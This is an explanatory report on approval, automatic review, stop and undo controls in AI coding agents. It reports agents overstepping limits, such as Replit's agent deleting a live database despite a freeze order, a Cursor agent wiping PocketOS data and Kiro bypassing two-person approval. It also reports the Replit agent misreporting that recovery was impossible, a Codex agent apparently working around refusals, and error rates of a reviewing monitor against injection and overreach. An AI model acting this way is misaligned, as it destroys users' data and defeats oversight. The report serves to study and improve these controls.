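Claude Code and Codex tell users when automatic review is on, but users may still misunderstand what it covers. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic documents in detail, the software first applies the user's rules to each action. It then allows reading and edits to files in the working directory, with a few exceptions for sensitive locations. Most of the remaining actions go to the reviewing model. These are mainly shell commands, network requests and calls to outside tools.

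The edit to the discount code therefore runs without review by a person or a model. Anthropic says in its engineering post that users can inspect such edits afterwards through version control, which assumes that the project uses it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, kept the same exemption when it ran auto mode. A user who believes that a second model checks everything will overestimate how closely the edits to her files have been reviewed.

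The programmer's own rules can also exempt actions from review by the second model. For example, a narrow rule allowing `npm test` lets test runs skip review. But the software suspends broad rules such as `Bash(python*)` while auto mode is on. The settings file doesn't change, so someone who tested a broad rule in Manual mode would wrongly expect it to work in auto mode.

The reviewing model receives only what the user wrote, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, excluding simple look-ups. The software removes the results of earlier tool calls because hostile text in a web page or file could otherwise influence the review. Anthropic found that adding those results and the agent's own messages made the model worse at catching actions that went too far.

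Removing the results makes some actions harder to review. If the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the reviewing model can't check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

### After a refusal, and how to switch review off

When the reviewing model blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve another attempt from a list of recently blocked actions. A task can therefore finish even though some of its planned steps were blocked.

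She can also approve a blocked action in the chat, but she has to be specific. Writing "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because it leaves out which branch the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers only the action she named. She can't lift some blocks through the chat, such as the one on sending secrets outside the project. For those, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

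In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that the software would end an unattended run after repeated blocks, because no user was there to ask. According to the November documentation, the software now skips the blocked action and lets the agent keep working. An overnight job could finish with steps missing. If the reviewing model fails to give a verdict, the software blocks the action, so a technical fault can look like a judgment about safety.

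A terminal user can switch off automatic review by pressing Shift+Tab to move from auto mode to Manual, and an administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. Switching to plan mode doesn't stop the review unless the user also turns off a separate setting, `useAutoModeDuringPlan`.

Users can review some actions and let the rest run. The programmer can stay in auto mode and add an "ask" rule for `Bash(git push *)`. Test runs then continue without her, while a push written in that form waits for her answer. This is a better use of "ask" than most of those in Yan's experiment, because the programmer knows exactly which decision she will be asked to make and why she wants to make it.

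### How often automatic review is wrong

A reviewing model can miss an action it should have blocked or block one it should have allowed. The following figures come from Anthropic's own tests and from a joint test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

| What the reviewing model judged | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from the work of Anthropic's employees | | 0.4% |
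| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% | |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's changes | 7% | |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

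The rate also reflects a choice about how many interruptions to accept. A quick check that leans towards blocking runs first, and a slower check then reviews the actions it flags. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower check reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Users who would accept more interruptions for more protection have no simple control for this, although they can add their own rules.

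The 11% comes from the experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted commands. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused six that the model allowed. This is strong evidence that the model spots obvious danger better than inattentive people do. It is weaker evidence about vague requests, where the difficulty is working out what the user meant.

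Anthropic made a similar distinction in March, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Anthropic later made auto mode the default, which makes sense if few people review carefully but could leave careful users worse off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users weren't randomly assigned to the modes, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work people did in each.

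Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, also tested auto mode against prompt injection, the use of hostile text in a web page or file to redirect an agent. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models, and none succeeded. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks off. The result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance, and users can learn little from it about what the review adds.

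*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of authorised ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The March results and this test are out of date, because both involved Sonnet 4.6 and the November documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default reviewing model.

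The figures differ so much because the tests contain different mixtures of obvious and ambiguous cases. A user can't judge from any single error rate how far to trust the review on her own task. She can make the agent's actions easier to review by naming the files, branches or accounts she wants it to change.

### Predicting the user's own answer

A model could also predict the user's answers from her earlier decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea for data sharing in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. In their study, 205 people in the United States imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data with particular tools. They could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once or refuse always.

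Their predictor gives a language model some of the person's past decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. It combines the model with a separate program that finds people who made similar decisions and suggests what this person would probably choose. Matching similar people, which is also how shops recommend products, helps when the person's own history is short.

The predictor matched people's answers 85.1% of the time. When Wu and colleagues kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests, so users would still have to answer the rest themselves. Across all requests, the predictor would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold.

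The predictor's 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because people chose to share in 69.3% of the test decisions, and a program that always answered "share" would have been right that often. With no record of a person's past decisions, the predictor's accuracy was only 66.9%, slightly worse than that program's. With one to four past decisions, it rose to 77.7%, so most of the predictor's value came from using the individual's past decisions.

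The test also left out every answer that applied only once, because Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" as settled preferences. On average, "always" and "never" made up less than half of the answers. In the rest, people wanted to decide again next time, as with the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment. The test therefore shows only that the predictor can repeat decisions people were ready to settle, which are probably the easier ones. Even among these, it did badly on some sensitive data, with only 59.1% accuracy on payment details, and it usually erred by refusing to share what the person would have shared.

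A predictor can also correctly predict what a user would choose when that choice is a bad one. Wu and colleagues had worked out which data each request needed, and no participant gave appropriate permissions throughout. Sharing too much was more common than sharing too little. When people wrongly believed that a request needed certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on these answers would also learn to share too much, and would score well because its predictions matched the answers.

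Training data collected in daily use could be worse. The participants had just answered questions about privacy and were thinking about what to share, whereas clicks made during work may reflect approval fatigue. If someone approves 97% of prompts without reading them, a program that always answers "yes" would match her answers 97% of the time, but it would also approve dangerous commands.

Michael and Roesner object more generally to systems that treat one decision as a guide to all future circumstances. They found two proposals that update permissions based on users' choices but give users no way to prevent or reverse the update. Wu and colleagues accept that preferences change and that users need ways to correct the predictor, but they leave designing these controls to later work.

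Yan's proposal for narrower rules would avoid some of this. After the user had approved several messages to the same colleague, the software would show her a rule allowing messages to that colleague and wait for her to confirm it. She could see what the software had inferred from her clicks and reject the rule if she had been approving out of habit. She could also look up the written rule later, which she couldn't do with a prediction hidden inside a model.

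## Stopping an agent, refusing an action and withdrawing a permission

A user can delete a saved rule she no longer wants, but she needs a different control to stop an agent that is already working. The two are easy to confuse because both feel like telling the agent "no". The table distinguishes five such controls.

| Control | Action in progress | Queued and background work | Permissions already granted | Effects already produced |
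|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop: end the run | Ends, if the software can still interrupt it | Ends, if the stop reaches it | Stay | Stay |
| Pause: hold the run so that it can continue later | Usually finishes first | Waits, if the pause reaches it | Stay | Stay |
| Redirect: give the agent a new instruction while it works | May finish first | Continues on the old instruction unless the agent passes on the new one | Stay | Stay |
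| Deny: refuse an action the agent has requested | The refused action never starts | Continues | Stay | Stay |
| Revoke: withdraw a permission granted earlier | May finish, because it has already passed the check | Loses the permission at the next check, if there is one | The withdrawn permission ends | Stay |

None of the five undoes what the agent has already done, and only revocation changes what it may do later. Suppose the programmer has allowed pushes for the whole session. If she stops the agent and types a new request in the same session, the agent can still push without asking.

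Redirecting is the weakest of the five, because a new instruction only adds text to the model's input. Wang and colleagues' collection includes an incident in which some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, told it to stop its sexual advances and reported that it continued or became more insistent. Typing "stop" into a chat may also be only a redirect. Summer Yue's messages from her phone didn't halt the agent that was deleting her email, but ending the program on her computer did.

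### Pressing stop after a message has gone out

Suppose the programmer asks the agent to fix the discount bug and email the 20 customers who paid the wrong total. The agent has sent one email and queued the other 19, while a subagent is correcting the totals in the order records. The programmer notices that the email promises a refund she hasn't agreed to, and presses stop.

The outcome depends on what the stop covers. The table compares what a stop could do under two possible designs. It does not describe the documented behaviour of any product.

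| Part of the work | The stop reaches only the main agent | The stop reaches the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Requests no more actions | Requests no more actions |
| Subagent | Goes on correcting records | Requests no more actions |
| The command the subagent has started | Runs to the end | The software tries to end it, perhaps with half the records corrected |
| The 19 queued emails | Go out | The software cancels them, unless the mail service already has them |
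| Permission to send email | Stays | Stays |
| The email already sent | Stays in the customer's inbox | Stays in the customer's inbox |

The main agent stops producing output in both cases, so the screen could look the same. She might not learn which design she has until customers start asking for their refunds.

A stop that reaches everything isn't always better if it cuts off a command halfway. Partly corrected records may be harder to sort out than records that are all wrong, and an interrupted payment can leave the user unsure whether she has paid. Letting the current action finish avoids these problems, but is the wrong choice when she wants to prevent that action. A product could offer both "stop now" and "stop after this step", but she would then have to choose quickly.

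Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users to stop a task immediately if something feels off, but doesn't explain what happens to an action that has already started. It also advises them to pause or delete scheduled tasks they no longer need. Stopping one run would presumably leave the next one scheduled.

Cowork can now run on Anthropic's servers, and according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it keeps working when the user closes her laptop. She therefore needs a working stop button, because switching off her own machine won't stop an agent that runs on those servers.

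An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone manages to stop it. Wang and colleagues describe a bot at an Australian telecommunications company that kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to halt it. Each cycle sent out more people and equipment, and stopping the bot did not recall them.

After a stop, the interface could list what has ended, what is still running, what the agent has already sent and which permissions remain. The programmer in the example could see from such a list, but not from the word "Stopped" alone, that she needed to write to one customer and check the order records.

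### What a "no" refuses

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had been debugging with Codex in a mode that should have made it ask for permission. The practitioner refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". They couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

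The agent may not have broken any rule. Under Codex's `on-request` policy, an agent would stop asking for approval if it found a way to finish inside the sandbox. The practitioner would also have seen no more requests if the agent had found a gap in the sandbox. The story is one person's recollection, and without a log nobody can tell which explanation is right.

A record of each later command and why it needed no approval could have settled the matter. Of the practitioners who answered the survey's permission questions, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done.

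The practitioner's "no" was also ambiguous, because it could have applied to one action, a method or a goal. The table shows each meaning for the programmer who refused a push.

| What she refuses | What she means | What the agent may still do | What the interface could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | "Don't push this now" | Ask again once she has read the change | "Not now" |
| A method | "Don't push at all" | Save the change as a file that she can send herself | "Never do it this way", which creates a deny rule |
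| A goal | "My colleagues mustn't get this change" | Keep working on her machine | "Don't try to achieve this", with a space to name the result she wants to prevent |

A plain "deny" button records only that the user refused the action. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users say more. They contrast forbidding an agent to read a file of passwords with forbidding any action that requires one of those passwords. An agent forbidden only to read the file could still look for the passwords elsewhere.

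There are good reasons to let the agent look for another way to do the task. If the programmer refuses access to real customer orders, the agent can test its fix on invented ones, which is probably what she would have suggested. If the agent gave up after every refusal, people who need the work done would also have a reason to approve more requests. According to Anthropic, when the safety review in Cowork's automatic mode blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

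That response suits an automatic block better than a refusal by the user. The automatic review blocks a particular action because it is dangerous, so a less dangerous action may be acceptable. A user may have refused for a reason the agent doesn't know. If she denied the push because the change is confidential, emailing it to a colleague would also disclose it. Salerno and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps pursuing something the user thinks she has already refused can severely damage her trust.

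After a user refuses an action, the agent should try an alternative only if the user's reason for refusing doesn't also apply to it. The agent can't tell the reason from a click on "deny", and asking every time would add questions for people who already skim the prompts.

A design that demands less of the user would treat "no" as refusing the action but keep a record of the refusal. If the agent later tried another action with the same result, the software would prompt her, even if her current mode would let the action run, and remind her of what she had refused. She would have to explain her refusal only in those cases.

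Refusing a goal requires software to recognise when different actions have the same result, and the errors of Yan's labelling program suggest how unreliable such judgments can be. Refusing a goal would therefore be less reliable than banning one command, and the interface shouldn't present the two as equally firm. For a firmer refusal, the programmer could remove the agent's access to the server login, which would block every action that needs it.

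### Folder access that outlived the task

A withdrawn permission should be easier to check than a refused action, because the user can repeat a request that worked before and see whether it now fails. Michael and Roesner did this with the commercial agents they tested in late May and early June 2026, and also checked whether the menus showed the change.

In Claude Cowork, they found no way to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. New sessions didn't inherit the access, but older sessions stayed in the app's history and kept their permissions when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only ways to end the access permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

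When Cowork asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning suggested that the permission would end once the user began a new task. The old task actually kept the permission, but a user who believed the warning would have had no reason to look for a way to revoke it.

Cowork has changed a good deal since then. As of 8 November 2026, new tasks on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Ultra plans run in the cloud and can reach connected folders only while the desktop app is open. The software checks each use of a local file against the permissions the user has set. Tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October continue to run there.

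Effective revocation requires the system to check the permission at every use, so that a withdrawal can take effect at the next file. These checks help only if the user can change the permission. Neither the November safety guidance nor Anthropic's release notes from June to 12 November describe a way to withdraw access to a folder from an older session. The June finding may therefore still hold, although Anthropic could have fixed the problem without announcing it.

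Closing the desktop app cuts a cloud session off from the user's folders, but the session can reach them again when the app reopens. Access can also return through a project, which is a saved collection of folders and instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation on working inside a project, a new session starts with the project's folders already connected. To withdraw access to a folder, a user would presumably have to remove it from the project as well.

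Research prototypes do no better. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of those six allow it only between sessions, so a user who changed their mind during a long run would have to end the session first. Michael and Roesner also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found that revocation options were sometimes missing or deceptive.

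An agent's permissions sometimes come from a person's account instead of the agent's own settings. Wang and colleagues report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve production changes. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Someone trying to revoke that access would have needed to look at the engineer's account.

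Withdrawing a permission also can't take back information that an agent or its provider already has. Microsoft Copilot continued to return stored copies of code from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners made them private or deleted them. Some of the copies contained keys and access tokens. If an agent has already read a password, the user needs to change the password as well as withdraw the agent's access.

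### Incidents in which people intervened too late

The Kiro and Copilot incidents come from the collection of 695 in which Wang and colleagues identified 12 ways that interaction between people and agents fails. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and searched for known agent products, the tag "agentic", and "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates and excluded 255 that involved no agent, no actual harm or no failure in the interaction with people.

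Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar ones. The team then revised the groups over more than 16 rounds. An incident can belong to several groups. As a check, the two researchers independently coded a fifth of the collection. They agreed well, with kappa scores for the failure modes ranging from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

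When Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records they hadn't selected, they found 23 relevant incidents that they had missed. At that rate, the databases would contain about 230 more, so the collection covers roughly three quarters of the relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes.

Five of the modes concern limits, interruptions and permissions. "High autonomy" in the table means the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched.

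| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The user could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | The user tried to stop the agent or bring in a person, and did not regain control | 42 | 17 |
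| Boundary violation | The agent went beyond what the user understood she had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | A permission for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |

Late intervention, more than any other kind, is concentrated among highly autonomous agents. A Cursor coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to read what was happening and press stop. The agent used an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed deletion. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion.

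Failed interventions were more common in systems with low autonomy, where they include chatbots that ignored a user's objections. The 261 boundary violations include cases other than overreach by agents, such as an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph.

OpenAI's Operator came closer to overreach when a journalist asked it to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. Feng and colleagues had placed Operator at the second of their five autonomy levels, but Wang and colleagues count this purchase as high autonomy because they coded the user's actual role when things went wrong.

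Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's configuration shapes its failures. The egg purchase supports this view, since an agent that could only report prices would have returned a list, and the PocketOS token case supports it too. But Wang and colleagues also write at one point that the configuration matters "rather than the model", which is too strong. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Either a tighter configuration or a model that followed the instruction could have prevented the deletion.

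Wang and colleagues did not test the claim directly. They propose doing so in future work by giving the same model the same task under different settings. The incidents at high autonomy also come mostly from later years, so some of the differences may reflect newer products or changes in what journalists chose to cover. Wang and colleagues describe the configuration as fixed at deployment, but a Claude Code user can change part of it during a task by pressing Shift+Tab.

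The databases lack much of the information needed to settle the question. According to Wang and colleagues, neither records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, whether the agent had to wait for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. Wang and colleagues had to work out the level of autonomy from the press reports behind each entry.

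Incident databases collect cases that caused harm or controversy, so they are unlikely to include cases where pressing stop prevented all harm. They therefore can't show how often pressing stop works. The companies that make agents could find out by logging when a user pressed stop and which actions still finished afterwards.

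## Checkpoints, undo and what cannot be reversed

Stopping an agent does not reverse actions it has already finished. Products offer separate controls for that, with names such as "undo", "rewind", "restore", "revert" and "rollback", but users can rarely tell from the name how much will be restored. The names cover four different operations.

| Operation | In the web shop | What it leaves in place |
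|---|---|---|
| Reverse the last step | The programmer takes back the agent's latest edit to the discount code | Everything the agent did before that edit |
| Restore a saved checkpoint | She returns the project to its state before her request | Whatever the checkpoint doesn't include |
| Restore the files but not the conversation, or the reverse | She brings back the old files and keeps the chat | A chat describing edits that no longer exist |
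| Compensate | She publishes a second change that cancels the first, or emails a correction | The first change in the history, and the first email in the inbox |

The first three return something to an earlier state, while compensation adds a new action to offset the old one. Once other people have received the result, compensation is usually the only option left, and it may work poorly. For example, a customer who was mistakenly promised a refund will still have read that promise, even if a correction follows.

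### Linear and selective undo

Research on human-computer interaction distinguishes linear from selective undo. Linear undo, which most word processors use, reverses steps in order from the most recent, so undoing an older step also undoes everything after it. Selective undo removes one earlier step and keeps the later ones. It is harder to build because later steps may depend on the earlier one. If an agent renames a function and a programmer then writes code that uses the new name, undoing only the rename breaks the programmer's code.

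Restoring a checkpoint normally discards all tracked changes made after it, including any the user wanted to keep. This is true of the coding agents Claude Code and Cline, but they save checkpoints at different intervals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves one before each user prompt. Cline saves one after every tool call. The bug fix took seven tool calls but only one prompt, so Claude Code has no checkpoint between the first call and the last. In Cline, the programmer could return to the point between the edit and the test run.

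### Files without the conversation, and the reverse

Claude Code's rewind menu can restore the code, the conversation or both, and Cline offers the same three choices. Conductor's *Checkpoints* describes a single revert that undoes the code changes and permanently deletes the messages, leaving the agent with no knowledge of either.

Restoring only the files or only the conversation leaves the model with a conversation that doesn't match the files. If the programmer restores only the conversation, the model's fix is still in the code but the model has no record of making it. If she restores only the files, the conversation still includes the model's report that the tests passed, even though the fix is gone. Cline recommends restoring only the files when the conversation was useful but the code broke something. That makes sense as long as the model learns that its edits are gone.

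Restoring a conversation can also make an action happen twice. If the agent emails a customer and the programmer then restores the conversation to a point before the email, the agent may send it again because it no longer has a record of the first one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites ACRFence, a research system that records irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that always restores the files and the conversation together, then adds a short summary of the abandoned attempt so the agent keeps what it learned. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this system completed more work than agents that carried on from their mistakes, started over with notes, or had a second model reject unsafe actions. The agent chose when to rewind and how far, so these tests don't show whether a person would pick the right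 option from a menu.

Some agents keep memories, permissions and unfinished tasks between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on such agents and found more research on storing and retrieving this information than on governing or recovering it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability". An agent that has saved a wrong conclusion to its memory could repeat a mistake even after the user has restored the files and the conversation.

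### Six steps and one rewind

Suppose the programmer asks the agent to fix the discount bug and tell the customer who reported it. Six things then happen:

1. The agent edits the discount code with its own editing tool.
2. It deletes an old price list with a shell command.
3. It runs a database migration, a script that changes how the database is organised, to make room for a second discount code.
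4. It pushes the code to the shared repository.
5. It emails the customer.
6. The programmer corrects a rounding error by hand, in the same file that the agent edited.

She then realises that the agent misunderstood the discount rules and returns to the checkpoint from just before her request. The table compares Claude Code with Replit, a service where people build and host apps with an agent's help.

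| Step | Claude Code's rewind | Replit's rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit by the agent's tool | Restores the old code | Restores the old code |
| 2. Deletion by shell command | The price list stays deleted | Brings the price list back |
| 3. Database migration | The database stays changed | Reverses it in the development database, never in the production database |
| 4. Push | The change stays in the shared repository | The change stays in the shared repository |
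| 5. Email | Stays in the customer's inbox | Stays in the customer's inbox |
| 6. Her own later edit | Probably removes it | Removes it |

Neither company claims that its control recalls pushed code or sent email, so the entries for steps 4 and 5 are inferences from what each company lists as restored. The Claude Code entry for step 6 is also an inference. Anthropic writes that checkpoints normally don't capture the user's own edits unless the session changed the same file, as it did here.

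Steps 1 and 2 turn out differently because Claude Code tracks only the changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic documents this clearly, but it is awkward for users to have to know it. Whether the programmer can rewind a deletion depends on which tool the agent chose, and she may not have noticed which one it used.

The menu helps only partly. It leaves out the options for restoring code when Claude Code has captured no file edits since the selected point. If the shell command had been the agent's only change, she could have inferred from the missing options that she couldn't rewind it. In the six-step example, though, the edit in step 1 makes "Restore code" appear, and choosing it brings back the discount code but leaves the price list deleted.

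Anthropic also notes that a rewind doesn't undo most edits by subagents and skips files that are links to files stored elsewhere. A warning gives the number of files skipped. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. A later rewind can end with the message "No files were restored". Anthropic tells users to rely on version control for permanent history.

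A partial rewind can also leave the project inconsistent. An agent often writes a database migration as a file and then runs it. Rewinding could remove the file but leave the change in the database, so the restored code would no longer match the data. Vybe, which makes a similar app builder, documents that restoring a checkpoint leaves new tables and data in the database, and that the published app keeps running the newer code until the user publishes again.

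Replit restores more than Claude Code does, since its rollback returns the project's files, the agent's memory and the development database (which holds test data) to the same moment. To recover the published app's live data, which is in the production database, the programmer has to use a separate control called point-in-time recovery. By default, it reaches back seven days.

That control replaces all the live data with an older version. If she restored the shop's database to its 10 a.m. state, orders placed since then would disappear from it. Replit warns that after a restore, a user can go back to an even earlier moment but not forward to a later one. Restoring production data doesn't change the app's code. To bring both back to the same moment, she must restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

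Replit's pages are inconsistent about whether a rollback includes the development database. According to an older page, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback doesn't change the database unless the user selects an extra option, but the newer page describes the database as part of every rollback. Someone who relied on the older page could lose test data they expected to keep. The confirmation dialog in the newer version lists what the rollback will affect, so it is a safer guide than either page.

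A preview would be safer still. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, describes one that loads the old code with a matching copy of the database, so the user can try the earlier version without affecting the live data.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who heads SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted his live database. Tom's Hardware reports that he had ordered a freeze: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the order was in `replit.md`, a file of instructions for the agent. The freeze was therefore an instruction to the model, like Summer Yue's order to wait.

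Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted screenshots of its answers. The agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. As with `python3 setup.py`, the text of the command didn't show that it could delete data. The agent said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the agent had said Replit's rollback did not support databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then tried a rollback, and it worked.

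The first of these claims also contradicted Replit's guide for users. According to the guide, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback reversed "any database changes" along with edits by the user and the agent. The Stack also observed that Lemkin seemed to have believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The details are less certain, because the number of records and the talk of panic come only from the agent. Only Lemkin reported the successful rollback, though he had no obvious reason to defend Replit at that point. It is unclear from his post whether every record was restored.

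A language model can give a confident answer about a rollback feature without checking it. To know whether Lemkin could recover the database, the agent would have needed to look up the available restore points, and none of these reports mentions that it did. If he had taken its answer as final, he might have given up on recoverable data. The opposite error would probably be worse, because an agent that wrongly told the user a deletion was reversible would encourage them to approve it.

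Nine months later, the Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's database misjudged the deletion in much the same way, calling it "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, later confirmed that the data had been recovered, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. For more than 30 hours, the hosting company Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, so deleting the volume removed both and left Crane no way to restore the data himself.

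People can misjudge reversibility too. Wang and colleagues describe the emails in Yue's case as irreversibly deleted, although the messages may only have gone to the trash.

A programmer can find out what a rewind restores in her own installation by testing it on disposable files and data. She could ask the agent to change one scratch file with its editing tool, change another with a shell command, and add a row to a test database, then rewind and check which changes were undone. The test would take a few minutes, and she would have to repeat it after major updates because what a rewind restores can change.

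Replit has since changed what rollback covers. SFist (2025) reports that Masad promised Lemkin to separate development databases from production ones and to improve rollback. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as standard for all new apps. Checkpoint rollback no longer changes production data, so a user who learned from Lemkin's case that it can restore a live database would now be wrong and would need point-in-time recovery instead.

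### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose that software classify an agent's action by reversibility before it runs. Their preprint, dated 17 November 2026, defines five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The agent or user can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
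| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without explicit approval |

R1 requires three conditions: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS case failed the second condition. An email fails the third as soon as it arrives, so intended messages to outsiders are R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

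Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They classed 333 of the tools as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that can change something do so irreversibly. The count weights every tool equally, however often agents call it, so it doesn't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

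Existing labels carry less information. The protocol lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but neither label can show that an action is reversible at a cost. Codex uses the destructive label to determine when to prompt the user. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare, the result differed from their classification for 118 tools.

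They also tested whether particular undo methods work. In one experiment, they edited a small text file, made a second edit to represent someone else's work, and tried to undo only the first.

| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Declines, and keeps both edits | Removes the first edit and keeps the later one |
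| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Declines, and keeps both edits | Declines, and keeps both edits |

Restoring the whole file is linear undo, and the merge is a form of selective undo. The merge did better than restoring the file when the edits were in separate places, but when edits overlap, someone has to look at the file and choose which words to keep.

The experiments with Git, the most common version control software, show that even "the last step" can be ambiguous. When a colleague saved a change after the agent had saved its own, the command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change from the branch history and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the latest change was still the agent's prevented this.

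Undoing changes to databases caused similar problems. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a table that the agent had created, the database looked as it had before the agent started, but the deletion also removed a row that somebody had added to the table in the meantime. In another test, the database's own `ROLLBACK` command could not undo an update because the agent's tool had already made it permanent.

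One experiment concerned an agent that closes a browser tab containing a user's unsaved draft. Reopening the tab restored text typed in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting. A user who has often reopened closed tabs without losing anything could easily expect that to work on every website.

These experiments used small local examples chosen to test particular claims. They show that an undo method can fail in these ways, but not how often it does in real projects. The changes were also made one at a time, so the experiments don't cover cases where a colleague edits a file during the restore.

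The classification has weaker support. AI helped to draft it, and Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 tools, approving AI-proposed ratings for 139 of them. Even so, his ratings matched the original class for only 75 tools. Agreement was worst for the 31 tools originally classed as exactly restorable, where a mistake would matter most. He kept one in that class and moved the other 30 to less reversible ones. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this was not an independent check. The five classes look useful as a vocabulary, but the class assigned to a particular tool is not yet well enough supported to rely on.

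### Whether undo can replace approval

Cline argues that checkpoints should change how people supervise an agent. Users can turn on automatic approval for edits and commands, review the finished work and restore an earlier checkpoint if something is wrong. Cline writes that with this approach "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero".

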